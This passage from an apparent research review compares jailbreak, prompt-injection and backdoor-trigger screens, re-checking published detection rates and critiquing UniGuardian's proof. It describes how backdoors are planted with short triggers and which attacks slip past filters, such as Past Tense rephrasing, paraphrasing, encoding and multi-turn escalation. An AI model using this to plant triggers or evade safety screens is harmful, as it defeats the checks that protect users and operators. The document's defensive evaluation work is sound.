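because an attack flagged at either stage cannot pass, and the two checks together cannot catch more than the sum of their separate catches. For DeepInception on Mistral, the results have Prompt Guard flagging 100% of prompts at input and yet passing 57% of attacks. InjecGuard supposedly flagged 25% at input and 37% at output and let nothing through, when at least 38% must have passed. Several numbers seem to have slipped into the wrong columns. The TAP and CodeChameleon figures above satisfy the formula and match the paper's separate charts to within about a point.

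### Is every attack caught by at least one filter?

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak method they tested, and that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated the threat. Judging this conclusion also requires knowing how the filters treat harmless prompts. The first two columns below cover the 417 pairs without a jailbreak, and the last covers Crescendo.

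| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Matched harmless prompts flagged | Crescendo prompts flagged, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI filter | 77% | 5% | 76% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 46% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 97% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 98% |

An operator who wants the catch rate of "at least one filter" has to block every prompt that any filter flags, including all the false alarms. Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt, so a set of filters that includes it will catch almost any jailbreak prompt but also block all normal use. Without Prompt Guard, the other five together would flag between 14% and 43% of the matched harmless prompts, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

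These false positive rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday traffic, because the harmless prompts deal with sensitive topics, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a request for instructions for remotely accessing an ATM is labeled harmless, but an operator might well want a filter to block it. One of the paper's charts implies somewhat different false positive rates, including 2% for GradSafe, but it also shows that Prompt Guard flagged everything.

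The best support for Xin and colleagues' conclusion comes from o3 alone. It flagged at least 89% of the prompts from every attack on every model, which is impressive for a filter with no special training for the job. This figure relies on the paper's charts for four Mistral results where the charts contradict the main table. o3 took 7.2 seconds and cost about one cent per sample, for input and output together, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds. The paper's discussion gives o3's time in milliseconds, but the table heading gives seconds, which is far more plausible for a reasoning model.

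The Crescendo test provides little evidence about whether a filter can recognise gradual escalation. Each filter's detection rate on GPT-4o is within one percentage point of its rate on the plain harmful prompts. Crescendo should be hard to spot from any one message, so at least some of these rates should have changed if the filters had received a gradual conversation. The text they received was probably close to the original request, perhaps because the last message stated it openly.

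Xin and colleagues also suggest that the final harmful output of a Crescendo attack can still be detected. But the attack succeeded on 43% of requests to GPT-4o, while the OpenAI filter flagged only 10% of the answers and Llama Guard 11%.

The main test is also static, because the attackers optimised their prompts against the model and didn't try to get past the filters. It supports the claim that existing jailbreaks often fail against a filtered system, but it doesn't measure how well the filters would work against attackers who try to evade them.

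### Why Prompt Guard's results contradict each other

In Xin and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard flagged nearly 100% of the prompts from most attacks. In the backdoor tests described earlier, Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.50 for it. The two results are compatible because a yes-or-no screen that flags everything has an AUROC of exactly 0.50, and Prompt Guard flagged all of Xin and colleagues' plain prompts, both harmful and harmless.

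The false alarms probably result from how Xin and colleagues read the classifier's output. Meta's model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists three labels for the classifier: benign, injection and jailbreak. Xin and colleagues added the probabilities for injection and jailbreak and flagged a prompt if the sum exceeded 0.99. This threshold is high, but the injection label covers a lot of ordinary language. Meta's example is a request to recommend one product over all others. Such a sentence would be suspicious in a web page that a model is reading, but a user who types it is just giving an instruction.

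Prompt Guard also flagged every harmful request in plain form, which fits this explanation, because a detector of attack style should let most of those requests through.

Wang and colleagues tested the same 86-million-parameter model, Prompt Guard, and got almost the opposite result. It caught 6% of DrAttack prompts, compared with 100% in Xin and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues' normalised scores also imply a false positive rate of only roughly 2% to 3% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The choice of harmless prompts can hardly explain a drop in that rate from 100%, since both sets are meant to be difficult. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the model's labels, but they may have counted only the jailbreak label as an attack.

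Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that Prompt Guard does not flag every prompt. In their test on Vicuna 7B, it lowered the success rate of the attack that Xin and colleagues call Adaptive only from 72% to 69%, whereas flagging every prompt would have lowered it to zero. Xin and colleagues' own paper contains an exception, or possibly an error. For CodeChameleon on Mistral, the main table shows Prompt Guard catching 100% of prompts, but a chart shows it catching none.

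The disagreement doesn't seem to come from the version of Prompt Guard. Xin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used the first version. Lin and colleagues almost certainly did too, because their study appeared in February 2025, two months before Meta released Prompt Guard 2. The second version also comes with 86 million parameters, so the size in the name doesn't distinguish the two. Meta tells developers to switch to the second version in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. That version has only two labels, benign and malicious, and according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, it drops the separate injection class and concentrates on explicit attacks. Its users wouldn't face the same choice about which labels to add up, so none of these scores should be applied to it.

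### How the two systematisations compare

Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations against nine attacks. The table shows, for six of the input screens, the share of attack prompts each one caught with Llama 3 8B as the target model. WildGuard, a moderation model that can classify prompts, answers and refusals, read only the prompt here.

| Screen | Found in use | GCG | TAP | DrAttack | ActorAttack (many turns) |
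| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | 44% | 61% | 54% | 16% | 3% |
| GradSafe | 40% | 23% | 42% | 58% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 92% | 6% | 6% | 0.5% |
| WildGuard | 97% | 98% | 94% | 50% | 24% |
| GuardReasoner | 99% | 100% | 93% | 64% | 26% |

The perplexity filter missed everything except some of the gibberish suffixes. WildGuard and GuardReasoner did much better on most attacks, but both missed about three quarters of the many-turn prompts. X-Teaming, a many-turn method that reacts to the guarded system, succeeded at least 90% of the time against nearly all the guardrails, including those that also read the model's answers. These results show much weaker protection than the Crescendo results from Xin and colleagues, and they are more believable.

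Llama Guard caught 54% of TAP prompts in Wang and colleagues' test, against 87% on Mistral in Xin and colleagues' test. Either of two differences could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues used an older version of Llama Guard based on Llama 2, whereas Xin and colleagues link to Llama Guard 3. Wang and colleagues also ran TAP against the complete guarded system, so it could react when the screen blocked a prompt.

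Catching more prompts did not always make the system much safer. Llama Guard caught about 30% of attack prompts on average, but the attack success rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.7%, because the model would have refused most of the prompts it blocked. GuardReasoner lowered the success rate the most, to 13.5%.

Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, but only in single-turn exchanges, so their results can't confirm or contradict the many-turn results. The two studies agree on several other points. GradSafe lowered the average attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points in both. SmoothLLM also did poorly in both. In Wang and colleagues' test, the average attack success rate was 30.3% with SmoothLLM, higher than with no guardrail. Hong and colleagues found that SmoothLLM helped slightly overall, but it turned a safe outcome into a harmful one for 6.7% of attack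 prompts on hosted models.

Both studies also find that strong blocking tends to hurt ordinary users. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts when given only the input, and less than 5% when also given the answer. Hong and colleagues tested a crude input filter that removes words such as "bomb" and "kill". On hosted models, it cut attack success from 26.6% to 9.9%, but it also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 69 percentage points. The filter is impractical for a real service, but it shows that a low attack success rate is easy to get if nothing else matters.

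A ranking of guardrails can depend on how it weighs protection against speed, memory use and false positives, which is a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues average five normalised measures: delay, memory use, false positives, attack success and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. Prompt Guard comes first, even though 60% of attack prompts got past it, because it is small and fast and produces few false positives. The version of GuardReasoner that reads only the prompt comes last, even though it had the lowest attack success rate. An operator with plenty of computing power would probably reverse that order.

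The attacks are harder to rank. On hosted models, Hong and colleagues found that prompt transformations, such as encoding and translation, led by 2.3 percentage points but trailed by 1.7 points when CodeChameleon was left out. Results also depend on the LLM that helps write the attack. With ABJAttack, which wraps requests in role descriptions, changing only the helper moved the success rate on Qwen3 8B from 27% to 61%. Some helpers refused to write part of the attack. Two papers' results for "PAIR" or "TAP" may therefore come from testing screens on quite different prompts.

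### Twenty-nine defences on one model

Chen and colleagues tested 29 defences against 19 attacks on Vicuna 7B. Only some of the defences are input screens; others retrain the model or change how it generates text. The results are attack success rates with the defence in place, so an attack also counts as a failure if the model itself refuses.

Chen and colleagues' perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 3%. Wang and colleagues' version caught only 38% of GCG prompts, probably because they set the threshold at the highest perplexity found among JailbreakBench's undisguised harmful requests. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more unusual, harmless text. Chen and colleagues do not report false alarms with these results, so we can't tell which filter better balances catching attacks against flagging harmless text. Against Morpheus, their own multi-turn attack,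 Chen and colleagues' filter reduced the success rate only from 77% to 55%.

Past Tense, the attack that best withstood the defences, rephrases a request as a question about the past. It succeeded 54% of the time with no defence, and none of the 29 defences brought it below 35%. The rephrased request contains almost nothing unusual, so screens for strange wording, role play or code have little to detect, and a harm classifier must distinguish it from ordinary questions about history.

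All these success rates depend heavily on the judge. Chen and colleagues had 19 evaluators assess the same attacks on Vicuna without a defence, and the success rate for PAIR ranged from 2% to 98%. It was 18% with HarmBench's classifier and 96% with GPT-4. Hong and colleagues found that a single judge's results can also vary with the prompt it is shown. They gave the HarmBench classifier the same saved answers twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the full attack prompt, and the success rate differed by 71 to 87 percentage points. A detection rate that counts every attack prompt avoids this problem, but the last column of the Mistral table is still affected because it relies on GPT-4 to classify answers as harmful.

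## Can one screen catch both backdoor triggers and jailbreaks?

Lin and colleagues built UniGuardian to catch both backdoor triggers and jailbreaks with one screen, reasoning that both attacks depend on a part of the prompt that steers the model. A backdoor attacker adjusts the model's weights until the trigger produces the wanted output, while a jailbreaker, who can't change the weights, adjusts the prompt. If an attack depends on a few words, masking them should change the model's predictions sharply, and UniGuardian measures that change.

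Lin and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the idea. Masking part of a trigger doesn't always disable it, especially if the attacker has repeated it or spread it over the prompt. Harmless prompts can also depend on a single word. If a user asks for the capital of France, masking "France" changes the answer.

### What Proposition 1 requires

Take a triggered prompt and two masks of the same size. Mask T covers at least one trigger word, and mask X covers none. Let F be the model's average loss on the attacker's intended output. Proposition 1, the main theoretical claim behind UniGuardian, states that, under certain conditions,

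F(T) ≥ F(X) + γ

for some margin γ above zero.

The proof needs the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes no faster than a constant H allows. The usual loss for language models always meets this condition. The demanding condition is about direction:

∇F · (Δ_T − Δ_X) ≥ γ + (H/2)(‖Δ_T‖² + ‖Δ_X‖²)

Here Δ_T and Δ_X are the changes in the logits under each mask, and ∇F is the gradient of the loss at the unmasked prompt. The left side estimates how much more mask T raises the loss than mask X does, treating the loss as linear. The terms with H allow for the error in that estimate.

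A very successful attack can hardly meet this condition. Suppose the model gives the attacker's one-token output a probability of 0.99. The gradient's length is then at most 0.014. With H = ½, which always works for a one-token output, the condition can't hold for any γ above ‖∇F‖²/H, which is at most 0.0004. Yet if masking the trigger cut the probability to 0.01, the loss would rise by about 4.6. The proof's estimate leaves out nearly all of this rise because it is made from a point where the loss is almost flat.

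The proposition also sets no limit on how strongly masking can affect a harmless prompt, so it gives little reason to expect UniGuardian to work or fail.

### UniGuardian's results

Lin and colleagues tested jailbreaks and prompt injections on four target models: Phi 3.5 mini (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. They tested backdoors only on Llama 3.1 8B.

To plant the backdoors, they inserted a trigger into about 2,600 (5%) of the 52,000 instructions in the Alpaca dataset and replaced the answers to those instructions with one fixed apology. The two triggers were "cf" and "I watched 3D movies". For each trigger, they trained one model in full and another through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. They then tested the four backdoored models on film reviews, open questions and text messages, with the trigger in half of the prompts. The jailbreak set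 was much smaller, with 262 prompts, some of them harmless. In every test they dropped attacks that failed, as described earlier.

UniGuardian had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in the twelve backdoor tests, and between 0.83 and 0.87 on the jailbreak set. The table compares it with other screens on the 8B model. The backdoor ranges cover three datasets and both ways of training.

| Screen | Jailbreak set | "cf" | "I watched 3D movies" |
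| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniGuardian | 0.85 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LLM judge | 0.82 | 0.84–0.96 | 0.76–0.96 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.67 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.65–0.99 |
| RAP | 0.61 | 0.52–0.92 | 0.50–0.82 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.78 | 0.13–0.28 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.48–0.50 |
| ONION | 0.19 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.29–0.41 |

On the 70B model, the LLM judge had an AUROC of 0.84 on jailbreaks and UniGuardian 0.83, although the paper describes UniGuardian as the best screen on every attack type and model size. UniGuardian's masking and measuring gave little or no advantage on jailbreaks over asking a model whether the prompt looked acceptable.

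### Why the planted backdoors may be the easier test

Both triggers are short, so a single mask can disable them. In another test, Lin and colleagues used the same three datasets and the same 8B model before any tampering, but appended a 17-word instruction to write an apology letter. The output was again an apology, but UniGuardian's AUROC was only 0.81 to 0.84, probably because a model can still follow a 17-word instruction when a few of its words are missing.

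A test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, supports the same conclusion. The prompt told an unmodified model to refuse any question containing "cf". UniGuardian, masking each word once, scored 0.93 on the 8B model and 0.96 on the 70B model, close to its backdoor results. Its performance seems to depend more on the trigger being short and working only when complete than on whether an attacker put the trigger in the model's weights.

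Jailbreak prompts are often long. Lin and colleagues use 1,235 tokens as a representative length, at which UniGuardian's default setting masks about 8 tokens in each copy of the prompt. They calculate that at least one copy will almost certainly have part of the attack masked. UniGuardian may therefore score lower on jailbreaks because they still work with so few tokens masked, and probably not because the masks miss the attack.

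The planted output may also make a trigger easier to detect. A trigger probably has its strongest effect on the opening words, where the model either apologises or starts to answer, and those words make up much of a one-sentence apology. A successful jailbreak can produce hundreds more words, and masking ordinary parts of the request also affects many of them, which makes the attack's effect harder to pick out.

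### Why content filters fail on triggers

Llama Guard scores near 0.5 on the backdoors because neither the triggered prompt nor the polite apology contains anything harmful. OpenAI's moderation service scores 0.50 in every test.

Granite Guardian, IBM's counterpart to Llama Guard, did far worse than chance. At worst, it gave the clean prompt a higher risk score than the triggered one in 87% of pairs. The most likely reason is the planted apology, which Granite Guardian saw because Lin and colleagues gave it the model's answer as well as the prompt. This is an inference that they did not test. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators labelled part of the training data using eight categories. Six of these counted as unsafe, and "AI Refusal" was not one of the six. A classifier trained on such labels could learn that an apology is even safer than an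 ordinary answer about a film, and it would then give triggered prompts a lower probability of risk than clean ones.

Some of the other results fit this explanation. When a misleading tag such as "#Sad" led to a wrong label but no apology, Granite Guardian's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. When the injected instruction led to an apology, the AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 across the four models. The apology may have lowered the risk score while the suspicious instruction raised it. However, Lin and colleagues used version 3.1, and Padhi and colleagues describe the earlier 3.0 models. Scoring the same prompts without the answers would be a simple way to test the explanation.

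Reversing Granite Guardian's ranking would give an AUROC of up to 0.87 on these backdoors. But the reversed ranking would be detecting refusals, so it would also flag correct refusals by a model with no backdoor.

### Perplexity points in opposite directions

ONION, which scores a prompt by its most out-of-place word, had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71 on the trigger "cf", but 0.29 to 0.41 on the fluent trigger sentence and 0.19 on the jailbreak set. Reversing the ranking would raise the jailbreak AUROC to 0.81. Long, fluent jailbreaks probably score below ordinary short prompts because of ONION's dilution problem. An operator would therefore have to flag high scores to catch "cf" and low scores to catch jailbreaks, which no single threshold can do.

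The reversed score of 0.81 is also not far below UniGuardian's 0.83 to 0.87, so length and fluency alone may separate much of this jailbreak set. UniGuardian could benefit from length too, because its suspicion score is the highest of many standardised values, and longer prompts get more masked copies and so more values. If the values followed a bell curve, the highest would average about 2.3 for a 30-word prompt with 60 copies and 3.4 for a 1,000-word prompt with 2,000 copies, even without an attack. Testing jailbreaks against harmless prompts of the same length would remove this advantage.

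### Paraphrases, several triggers and human-written jailbreaks

Lin and colleagues ran three further tests that varied the form of the attack. In one, they used AdvPrompter to paraphrase openly malicious prompts in subtler words. On Llama 3.1 8B, UniGuardian's AUROC fell to 0.67. The LLM judge did better, at 0.81, because the rewritten prompts still named the harmful subject. ONION, Granite Guardian and both sizes of Llama Guard all scored between 0.47 and 0.55.

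In the test with several triggers, the model was trained with a backdoor that either "cf" or "bb" could activate. A third of the triggered prompts contained "cf", a third "bb" and a third both, at random positions. UniGuardian's AUROC was 0.98 to 1.00. This is surprisingly high because, when both triggers are present, a mask has to cover both to stop the attack. At the default settings, only about one in five 50-word prompts with both triggers would get any masked copy that covers both.

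If the remaining prompts with both triggers looked no more suspicious than clean ones, the AUROC would be around 0.87. UniGuardian must therefore usually detect a weaker effect. Masking one of two triggers may make the model less certain of the apology without stopping the model from giving it. Lin and colleagues also tried three or more triggers, but training the model to respond to them cut its accuracy on maths-style problems from about 68% to below 56%. They left these backdoors out as unrealistic.

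The most favourable jailbreak results come from the human-written prompts in HarmBench. UniGuardian had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 across the four models, compared with about 0.55 for the LLM judge. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that their screen works on natural jailbreaks. They don't describe the harmless prompts in the comparison, which weakens the evidence because length could again explain part of the gap.

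The other screens' weak scores are also puzzling. Llama Guard 3 8B scored between 0.45 and 0.57 on these prompts, but in Xin and colleagues' tests Llama Guard caught most jailbreaks from several methods and flagged only 6% of matched harmless prompts. The requests in the HarmBench jailbreaks may be unusually well disguised, or the harmless prompts may have made the task unusually hard for a content filter. Until someone repeats the test with a known set of harmless prompts, it is safer to rely on the lower scores from the 262-prompt jailbreak set.

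BEAT is a better-documented example of a backdoor screen that also catches jailbreaks. Yi and colleagues tested it on Vicuna 7B, a model with no backdoor, using only jailbreaks that worked.

| Jailbreak | AUROC | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A template of harmful questions with answers | 0.99 | 96% |
| One GCG suffix for many requests | 0.97 | 85% |
| A separate GCG suffix for each request | 0.91 | 55% |

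A reusable suffix or template tends to make the model answer BEAT's harmful probe, much as a backdoor trigger does. A suffix fitted to one request does this less reliably. A fluent excuse that makes sense for only one request, such as a journalist's need for a particular example, would probably be even harder to catch this way.

### Do the attacks work the same way inside the model?

UniGuardian only needs triggers and jailbreaks to have a similar effect on the output. For screens that read the model's internal state, it also matters whether the two produce that effect through the same internal process. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that they often do not.

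Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and acted as an auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the attack succeeded. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Many other tokens also worked. In one 8B model with a backdoor meant to suppress refusals, the median non-trigger token succeeded 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues treat these accidental successes as jailbreaks.

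To tell them apart from triggers, they measured B, the strength of the model's internal refusal signal. They then calculated

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last layers and x for the input. M describes how a change in the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises the strength of this link in one number. The final score is

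ρ = σ₁ with the token / σ₁ without it

On a prompt that the model refuses, σ₁ is large. Nearly all planted triggers reduced it to 80% or less of its original value, but most of the other successful tokens did not. A token can therefore elicit a harmful answer without suppressing the refusal mechanism the way a trigger does. A screen that flagged low values of ρ would catch triggers but miss most of these accidental jailbreaks.

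This is good evidence of a difference, but only for a narrow kind of jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues used random tokens on models that had already been through poisoned training. They did not test role play, persuasion or other human-written jailbreaks on a clean model. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that successful jailbreak prompts often produce internal states similar to those of safe prompts, so the model does not recognize the harm. If such prompts barely activate the refusal signal, they might also lower σ₁, and ρ would not separate them from triggers. *JailbreakLens* also found that, with some gradient-based jailbreaks, refusal words remain likely but words of agreement become even more likely. Jailbreaks may therefore differ from one another as much as they differ from backdoors.

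Different backdoors can act through some of the same features inside a model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features. In Qwen3 8B, five features shifted strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features cut the success rate of another backdoor, which flipped sentiment labels, by 96 percentage points.

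Detection transferred less well. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on a single backdoor that unlocks harmful answers and applied it to other backdoors, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. An internal detector that transfers poorly between backdoors is unlikely to catch ordinary jailbreaks without further training, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test any jailbreaks.

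Whether one screen can catch both may depend more on the attacker's goal than on the method. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) starts from the idea that backdoors with the same goal may share a mechanism even if their triggers differ, because each has to switch the model from refusing to answering. A jailbreak has to do the same, so it is more plausible that jailbreaks share an internal signal with backdoors that unlock harmful answers than with backdoors that flip film-review labels.

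### One score or two screens?

A single score can rank both backdoor triggers and jailbreaks above harmless prompts, as UniGuardian's does, but UniGuardian detects backdoor triggers more reliably. Suppose the threshold allows 1% false positives, and the scores for attacks and harmless prompts follow bell curves with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.99, typical of the backdoor tests, would then mean catching about 83% of attacks, while an AUROC of 0.85, as on the jailbreak set, would mean catching about 19%. These percentages are illustrative, since real scores may not follow this pattern.

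Another option is to use the same measurements for both attacks but train separate detectors. *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) replaces prompt tokens and skips layers one at a time, then records the effect on the model. It uses these measurements to train one detector each for jailbreaks, backdoors, lies and toxic answers, with an average AUROC above 0.98. But training the backdoor detector requires examples of triggered prompts, which a defender facing an unknown trigger doesn't have.

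On this evidence, an operator who worries about both attacks needs one screen that measures how the model reacts and another that checks the content of the request. The first is needed because a harmless-looking trigger contains nothing for a content filter to detect, and the second because a paraphrased request may have no small part that a mask can disable. Lin and colleagues also recommend combining UniGuardian with a content classifier such as Llama Guard or Granite Guardian when an attacker rewrites the whole prompt. But both classifiers scored close to chance in their own paraphrasing test, so the LLM judge, which scored 0.81, would have been a better choice.

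The false alarms of two screens can add up. To keep the total false alarm rate at or below 1%, the operator could limit each screen to 0.5%, but each would then catch fewer attacks than it could at 1%.

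## Does a score earned in one setting carry over to another?

To measure how well a score carries over, a tester fixes the screen and its threshold, changes one part of the attack setting, and reports how far the detection rate falls and the false positive rate rises. Few studies do exactly this. Many change several things at once or pick a new threshold for each test set, so a drop can be hard to explain. Large drops are common, even though no attacker in the tests below was trying to get past the screen.

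### A new kind of backdoor

BEAT, which looks for prompts that switch off the model's refusals, has some of the best published scores. Yi and colleagues tested it on backdoors that unlock harmful answers. They planted a word, a phrase or a long text as the trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and also used five backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B released by other researchers. In every combination, BEAT's AUROC was at least 0.98 and it caught all triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the AUROC fell to 0.94 with one harmful probe and 0.97 with three.

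BEAT's score carried over well between triggers and between target models. But all the backdoors had the same effect, and all the models had been through safety training.

In May 2026, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reported a test of BEAT on a backdoor called EmbedX, which changes the embeddings of "mn", "gogle" and "cf" so that any of them changes the label a model gives a text. The triggers worked every time, making the model label film reviews as negative and news articles as sport.

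| Target model | Film reviews: AUROC | Film reviews: detection at 5% false positives | News: AUROC | News: detection at 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 0.80 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Llama 3B | 0.51 | 0% | 0.55 | 2% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.81 | 0% | 0.93 | 1% |

According to the paper, the failure happens because flipping a label doesn't affect refusals, which is the blind spot described earlier. On Llama 3B, the average suspicion score for film reviews was 0.115 without a trigger and 0.118 with one.

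That explanation is plausible, but the test also switched the target models to small base models, which lack safety training, and that alone is a problem for BEAT. The experiment that produced BEAT's reversed scores helps a little to separate the two, because it also included a safety-trained Llama 3B. The backdoor removed that model's refusals, which is the effect BEAT relies on. The AUROC was 0.74, and BEAT caught 2% of triggered prompts at a 5% false positive rate. This apparently severe loss is hard to interpret because the trigger's success rate is not reported for this result. If the trigger rarely worked, BEAT had little to detect. In three other experiments with the same backdoor and model, the paper reports success rates of 80%, 84% and 2%.

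In one test of multimodal models, which read images as well as text, Zhang and colleagues changed only the trigger, keeping the same model, questions and attacker's goal. STRIP, the screen that perturbs an input and looks for stable outputs, had an AUROC of 0.89 when the trigger was a small logo in the image. When they retrained the backdoor with a pattern blended into the whole image, STRIP's AUROC fell to 0.47, and its detection rate at 5% false positives fell from 69% to 3%.

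### A new source of prompts

To test a classifier, researchers usually split a collection of prompts at random, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. The test prompts are new to the classifier, but they come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared random splits with a test that trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The collection had 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless text. The screens were simple classifiers that read the hidden state of a target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits, while the combined AUROC on the left-out datasets was 0.912. On three other models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

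The drop varied a lot between datasets. The table gives accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B for the six datasets that have an official test set. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Trained on other prompts from this dataset | Dataset left out of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jayavibhav (mixed injections and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
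| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

A classifier can do well on a random split by learning to recognise the dataset. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the correct label. For example, with some of the Enron emails in the training data, the classifier can learn that ordinary office email is harmless. When they are all left out of training, many of the remaining emails contain attacks, which may be why the classifier flagged 17% of the Enron emails.

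Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Guessing would be right about 5.6% of the time. Fomin also broke the model's hidden state into separate features and checked how much weight the attack classifier gave each one as datasets were left out. For feature j, the retention score is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is the feature's weight after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight with dataset i left out. A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing has a score near 1. Fomin counted features below 0.5 as shortcuts, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama fell below that line.

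This shows that shortcuts exist, but not that they cause the whole gap. Removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only about 0.001, perhaps because other features carry the same information. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources also failed to close the gap.

Part of the gap may come from how Fomin combined the results. A differently trained classifier scores each left-out dataset, and the combined AUROC compares scores across all of them. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the AUROC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, but they depend on a threshold of 0.5, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

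### A new family of attacks

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) left types of attack, rather than datasets, out of the training data. It had no encoded attacks, no attacks split into pieces and no prompts in other languages. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split but 75.5% accurate on a test set that included the missing types, where flagging everything would have scored 66.0%. In a repeat of the experiment, it caught every attack of the types it had trained on, 88% of the split attacks and 18% of the encoded ones.

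The 100% score was probably too easy to get, because 70% of the test prompts in the random split shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

Adding just 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data taught the classifier to flag encoded text, whatever the text said. Akhi tested it on encodings that appeared nowhere in the dataset, using both harmless and malicious instructions. Detection of the malicious ones rose from 23% to 96%, but the share of harmless ones flagged also rose, from 8% to 91%. A test with only encoded attacks would not have shown this increase in false positives.

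Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in MTK, the screen that compares a prompt's hidden states with stored examples. Changing the stored examples to detect one jailbreak family better could make MTK worse at detecting others.

### One detector in several tests

Three of these studies tested ProtectAI v2, a released prompt-injection classifier, without retraining it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) used it through LLM Guard, a toolkit for screening prompts and answers. For the result below, the harmless prompts came from NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain attack-like words.

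| Test | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Akhi, unfamiliar encodings | 98% | 88% |
| Akhi, human-written injections | 37% | 0% |
| Fomin, password extraction | 100% | 4% |
| Fomin, injections hidden in emails, documents and tool results | 8% | 4% |
| Akinrele and Gowda, injections mixed with NotInject | 0.3% | 5% |

For the last row, Akinrele and Gowda picked the threshold that gave 5% false positives on that test set. The other rows use the detector's normal settings. Someone who read only one of these papers could conclude that ProtectAI v2 was excellent or worthless, depending on the paper.

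Akinrele and Gowda also trained their own classifiers on three public datasets. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa text classifier caught 96% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate on prompts from those datasets. On a test set of harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless instructions from another source, it caught 58% at the same false positive rate. They set the threshold separately for each test set, so reusing a threshold did not cause the drop. The 96% is a rough figure because the first test set had only 40 harmless prompts, and 5% of 40 is two false alarms.

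The ranking of the screens also changed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had the lowest macro-F1 on prompts from the familiar datasets, about 0.60, but the highest on the NotInject mixture, about 0.81. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless prompts.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A screen's score can also fail to carry over when the harmless traffic changes. For example, a screen could wrongly flag the ordinary programming question "How do I make the parser ignore whitespace?" because many injections also use the word "ignore."

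*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject to measure how often screens block such prompts. To find suitable words, its authors ranked the words in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts by frequency, and calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

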